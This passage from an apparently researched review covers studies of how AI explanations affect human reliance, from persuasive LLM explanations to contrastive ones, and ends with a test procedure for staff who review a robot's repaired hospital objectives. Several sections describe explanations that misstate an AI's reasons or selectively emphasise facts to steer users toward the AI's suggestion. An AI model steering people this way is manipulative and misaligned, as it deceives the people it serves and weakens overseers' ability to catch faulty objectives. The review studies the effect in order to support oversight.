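| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's predictions. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.09 means that the average person who saw explanations would do better than about 54% of those who saw only predictions. The weaker studies reported larger benefits. One source of bias Haag identified was removing eligible participants after random assignment, as the planning experiments did with people who asked no questions. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others.

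An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help and harm about equally. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found some evidence for the second possibility. Their 320 participants judged whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

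Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), but reliance did (p = 0.03). The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every judgement whether they had been correct. Staff who approve a repair get no such feedback, so they would have less chance to notice when an explanation misled them.

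Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are, especially when the explanations are long. People overestimated less when the style of the explanations matched the model's confidence. A tool that explains a repair could also match its wording to its confidence. For example, if the planner has only timed out, the tool could report "I found no plan in ten minutes" instead of "there is no plan."

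Describing consequences may also make advice more persuasive. In a pilot study with 121 people, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measured over-reliance on recommendations about loan applications. Over-reliance was 62.0% without explanations, 62.5% with explanations based on the applicant's features, and 70.9% with explanations that predicted an outcome. With about 40 people per group, the increase could be due to chance. The possible effect deserves a larger test because tools that help people choose a repair also predict each option's consequences.

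Even experienced people may make worse decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations than when it only gives them. Research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals suggests this, according to the press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026).

### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

The contrastive explanations in planning tools answer questions people ask. A system could also predict what a person is likely to get wrong and address it before they ask. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people.

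Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven forms of exercise for that person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the best answer is pilates. To predict such mistakes, the researchers trained a model on choices that other people had made without help. The explanation compared the AI's suggestion with the predicted choice and covered only the points on which they differed, such as flexibility in Natalie's case.

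Each participant answered five questions alone, 14 with one type of help, and five more alone. The last five answers, adjusted for the first five, measured what participants had learned. The AI was right on ten of the 14 assisted questions (about 71%).

| Help | Correct afterwards, alone | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Suggestion with reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
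| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Own answer first, then a comparison with it | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the comparison with a predicted choice than from ordinary reasons (p = 0.02), but the difference was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The benefit was larger for people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking (52% correct afterwards, compared with 42% for low scorers). Buçinca and colleagues removed people with very low scores only from the groups that had AI help, so comparing those groups with the group that had no help is less reliable.

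The explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help. The 58% figure probably overstates how often the AI misled people. The researchers based the AI's wrong suggestions on the most likely human mistakes, so some participants would have chosen the same exercise anyway.

The comparison was also weak when the AI was wrong, because the alternative it showed was wrong too. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that participants compared two bad answers and picked the better one. The same could happen with repairs. If a tool compares dropping the medicines and samples (a loss of 8) with dropping the medicines and the reserve (a loss of 11), a nurse will sensibly choose the first. She can't tell from that comparison that dropping the linen and meals would lose only 6.

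### Judging before the explanation appears

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer makes them think about the problem themselves. People disliked deciding first, but Buçinca and colleagues report that it significantly reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, in which the explanations gave only the reasons for the AI's suggestion.

In their own experiment, answering first did not reduce over-reliance, which was 59% when people answered first and 58% when they saw the comparison with a predicted choice straight away. They suggest that an explanation of why someone's own answer is worse than the AI's may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than the other group.

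Recording a first judgement is still useful because it shows who changed their mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reveals the prediction and the explanation at different stages, which separates their effects. In the hospital, staff could judge the original conflict, then see the proposed repair, and only then read the reasons for it. If they accept a faulty repair before reading the reasons, the explanation didn't cause the mistake.

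### When explanations help people reject a wrong answer

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe how an explanation could expose an error by seeming illogical, contradicting itself or conflicting with something the person already knows. For this to work, the explanation must be specific enough to check. A nurse who is told "Medicines take 30 minutes and linen takes 25, on separate trips" can object that both go to the same ward, but she would have nothing to check if told only that the robot doesn't have time.

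Detail alone doesn't make an explanation useful. In one set of experiments, people checked whether claims about a contract were correct while seeing the AI's prediction and its confidence. Adding highlighted passages or influential training examples didn't improve their decisions further.

Several other studies found benefits under particular conditions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. It adds that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one disagree. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which showing people evidence for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on a language model's wrong answers. In these cases, the explanation gave people some reason to doubt the answer. A tool for repairing objectives could likewise give the best argument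 against each repair, such as "this plan saves 45 minutes but doesn't specify where the robot stops".

Telling people how uncertain a prediction is can also encourage them to think, but only if they understand the uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool with nurses and shift planners. It forecast how many staff a ward would need and showed a range around each forecast. Participants often misinterpreted the ranges, which also made them less confident in their decisions.

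### Taking one conflict for the whole problem

If the hospital's tool shows only the conflict between medicines, linen and meals, the staff may drop the meals and consider the matter settled, although other conflicts remain.

The nurse-scheduling study comes closest to this situation, because its tool suggests changes to an existing plan. The tool adds up penalties for staffing problems and broken rules, then looks for single-shift changes that lower the total. Its explanation for each change gives only the penalty that falls the most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". Other penalties may fall less or rise, and a planner who reads only the explanation won't know. Participants liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they were. Rollwagen and colleagues did not report whether anyone mistook the one stated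 reason for the full effect of a change.

Running the check again after each repair will reveal any conflicts that remain, but it won't show whether the staff understood the problem. To test that, someone can ask them, "If we drop the meals, can the robot do everything else?" A person who says yes has mistaken one conflict for the only one. People also make the opposite mistake and change more than they need to, so they should also be asked what they could restore.

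### Steering people towards a repair

An explanation can change someone's decision even when the advice stays the same. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) showed this with 167 participants. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date.

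Participants first made decisions without AI, which let the researchers estimate the criteria each person used. In the main part, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The AI's predictions were never altered, but the researchers mixed the criteria in the explanation:

criteria shown = (1 − α) × AI's criteria + α × participant's criteria.

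Suppose the AI gives education a weight of 0.8 and a participant gives it 0.2. At α = 0, the explanation shows the AI's true weight of 0.8. At α = 0.75, it shows 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, which is closer to the participant's view but misrepresents the AI's reasons. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels of α and did not know that the explanations were adjusted.

In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher, though 0.25 was enough in the dating task. In the reoffending task, people's trust and satisfaction increased, but their agreement with the AI did not change significantly, so their decisions did not improve. The steering occurred even though everyone had made an initial decision.

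The participants learned about the adjustment only after making their decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosing it would weaken its effect. For the high-stakes task, 71.8% disapproved of the adjustment, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said disclosure should be mandatory.

*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) reviews an approach in which a program predicts how each explanation will influence a user, then emphasises some of them to guide the user towards the decision the AI suggests. This could prevent mistakes if the suggestion is right, but if the AI's objective is faulty, it would make the people who are supposed to catch the fault more likely to miss it.

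An explanation can appeal to someone's own values without manipulating them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reading advice on dilemmas preferred an advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values supported. Such advice can point out an option the person has overlooked. But people's preference for an advisor doesn't show that its advice is better.

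A repair tool could steer people using only true statements. For example, it might tell a nurse who cares about clean beds that one repair "keeps the linen round" and another "cancels the linen round", but leave out that the first cancels the medicines. Yang and colleagues tested explanations that misstated the AI's reasons, so their results may not apply to explanations that are true but selective. As a precaution, the tool could list what each repair keeps, drops and loses, using the same format for all of them. The hospital could also show the repairs to different staff in different orders, to check whether the order influences their choices.

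### A procedure for reviewers

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing how they use it. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2024) found that people don't always perform best with the explanations they prefer. In the exercise experiment, feeling competent did not correlate with learning, and people who scored higher on a measure of connection to the AI, which included trust, over-relied on it slightly more (r = 0.22).

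A reviewer can check understanding more directly in three steps. Researchers have used parts of this procedure in other tasks, but none of the studies described here tested it on repaired objectives.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Ask people to predict behaviour | Sanneman and Shah proposed similar tests for reward functions but reported no results |
| Plant known faults | Experiments on AI advice and formal specifications have measured errors this way |
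| Compare confidence with accuracy | Experiments on AI advice and formal specifications have measured both |

**1. The reviewer should ask people to predict behaviour under the repaired objective before showing them a simulation.** For the repair that drops linen and meals, the reviewer might ask, "Where could the robot be when it finishes?" If a nurse answers "on a ward" but the planner finds a permitted round that ends in the basement, either she has misunderstood the objective or the objective is wrong. A correct prediction is only partial evidence of good judgement, since Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues cite research showing that explanations affect prediction and decision-making differently.

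**2. Planting a known fault.** The reviewer mixes sound repairs with faulty ones and tells people that some contain faults. One faulty repair might drop only the medicines, which isn't enough because the other requirements take 70 minutes. Another might let the robot use its emergency reserve for deliveries. The sound repairs are necessary because someone could catch every fault by rejecting everything. They also reveal who trusts the tool too little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports this problem among people who overestimated their own performance.

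Catching a few planted faults doesn't prove much about a reviewer. A reviewer who catches five out of five could still miss up to 45% of similar faults (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Catching 20 out of 20 lowers that limit to about 14%. The reviewer has to remove every planted fault before anyone gives the objectives to the robot.

**3. Compare confidence with accuracy.** People rate how sure they are of each judgement, from 50% (a guess between "sound" and "faulty") to 100%. If a nurse averages 90% but judges only six of ten repairs correctly, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The reviewer should also compare her confidence on the faults she caught with her confidence on those she missed. If it is the same for both, the hospital can't use it to choose which of her approvals to recheck, so someone should simulate all the repairs she approved.
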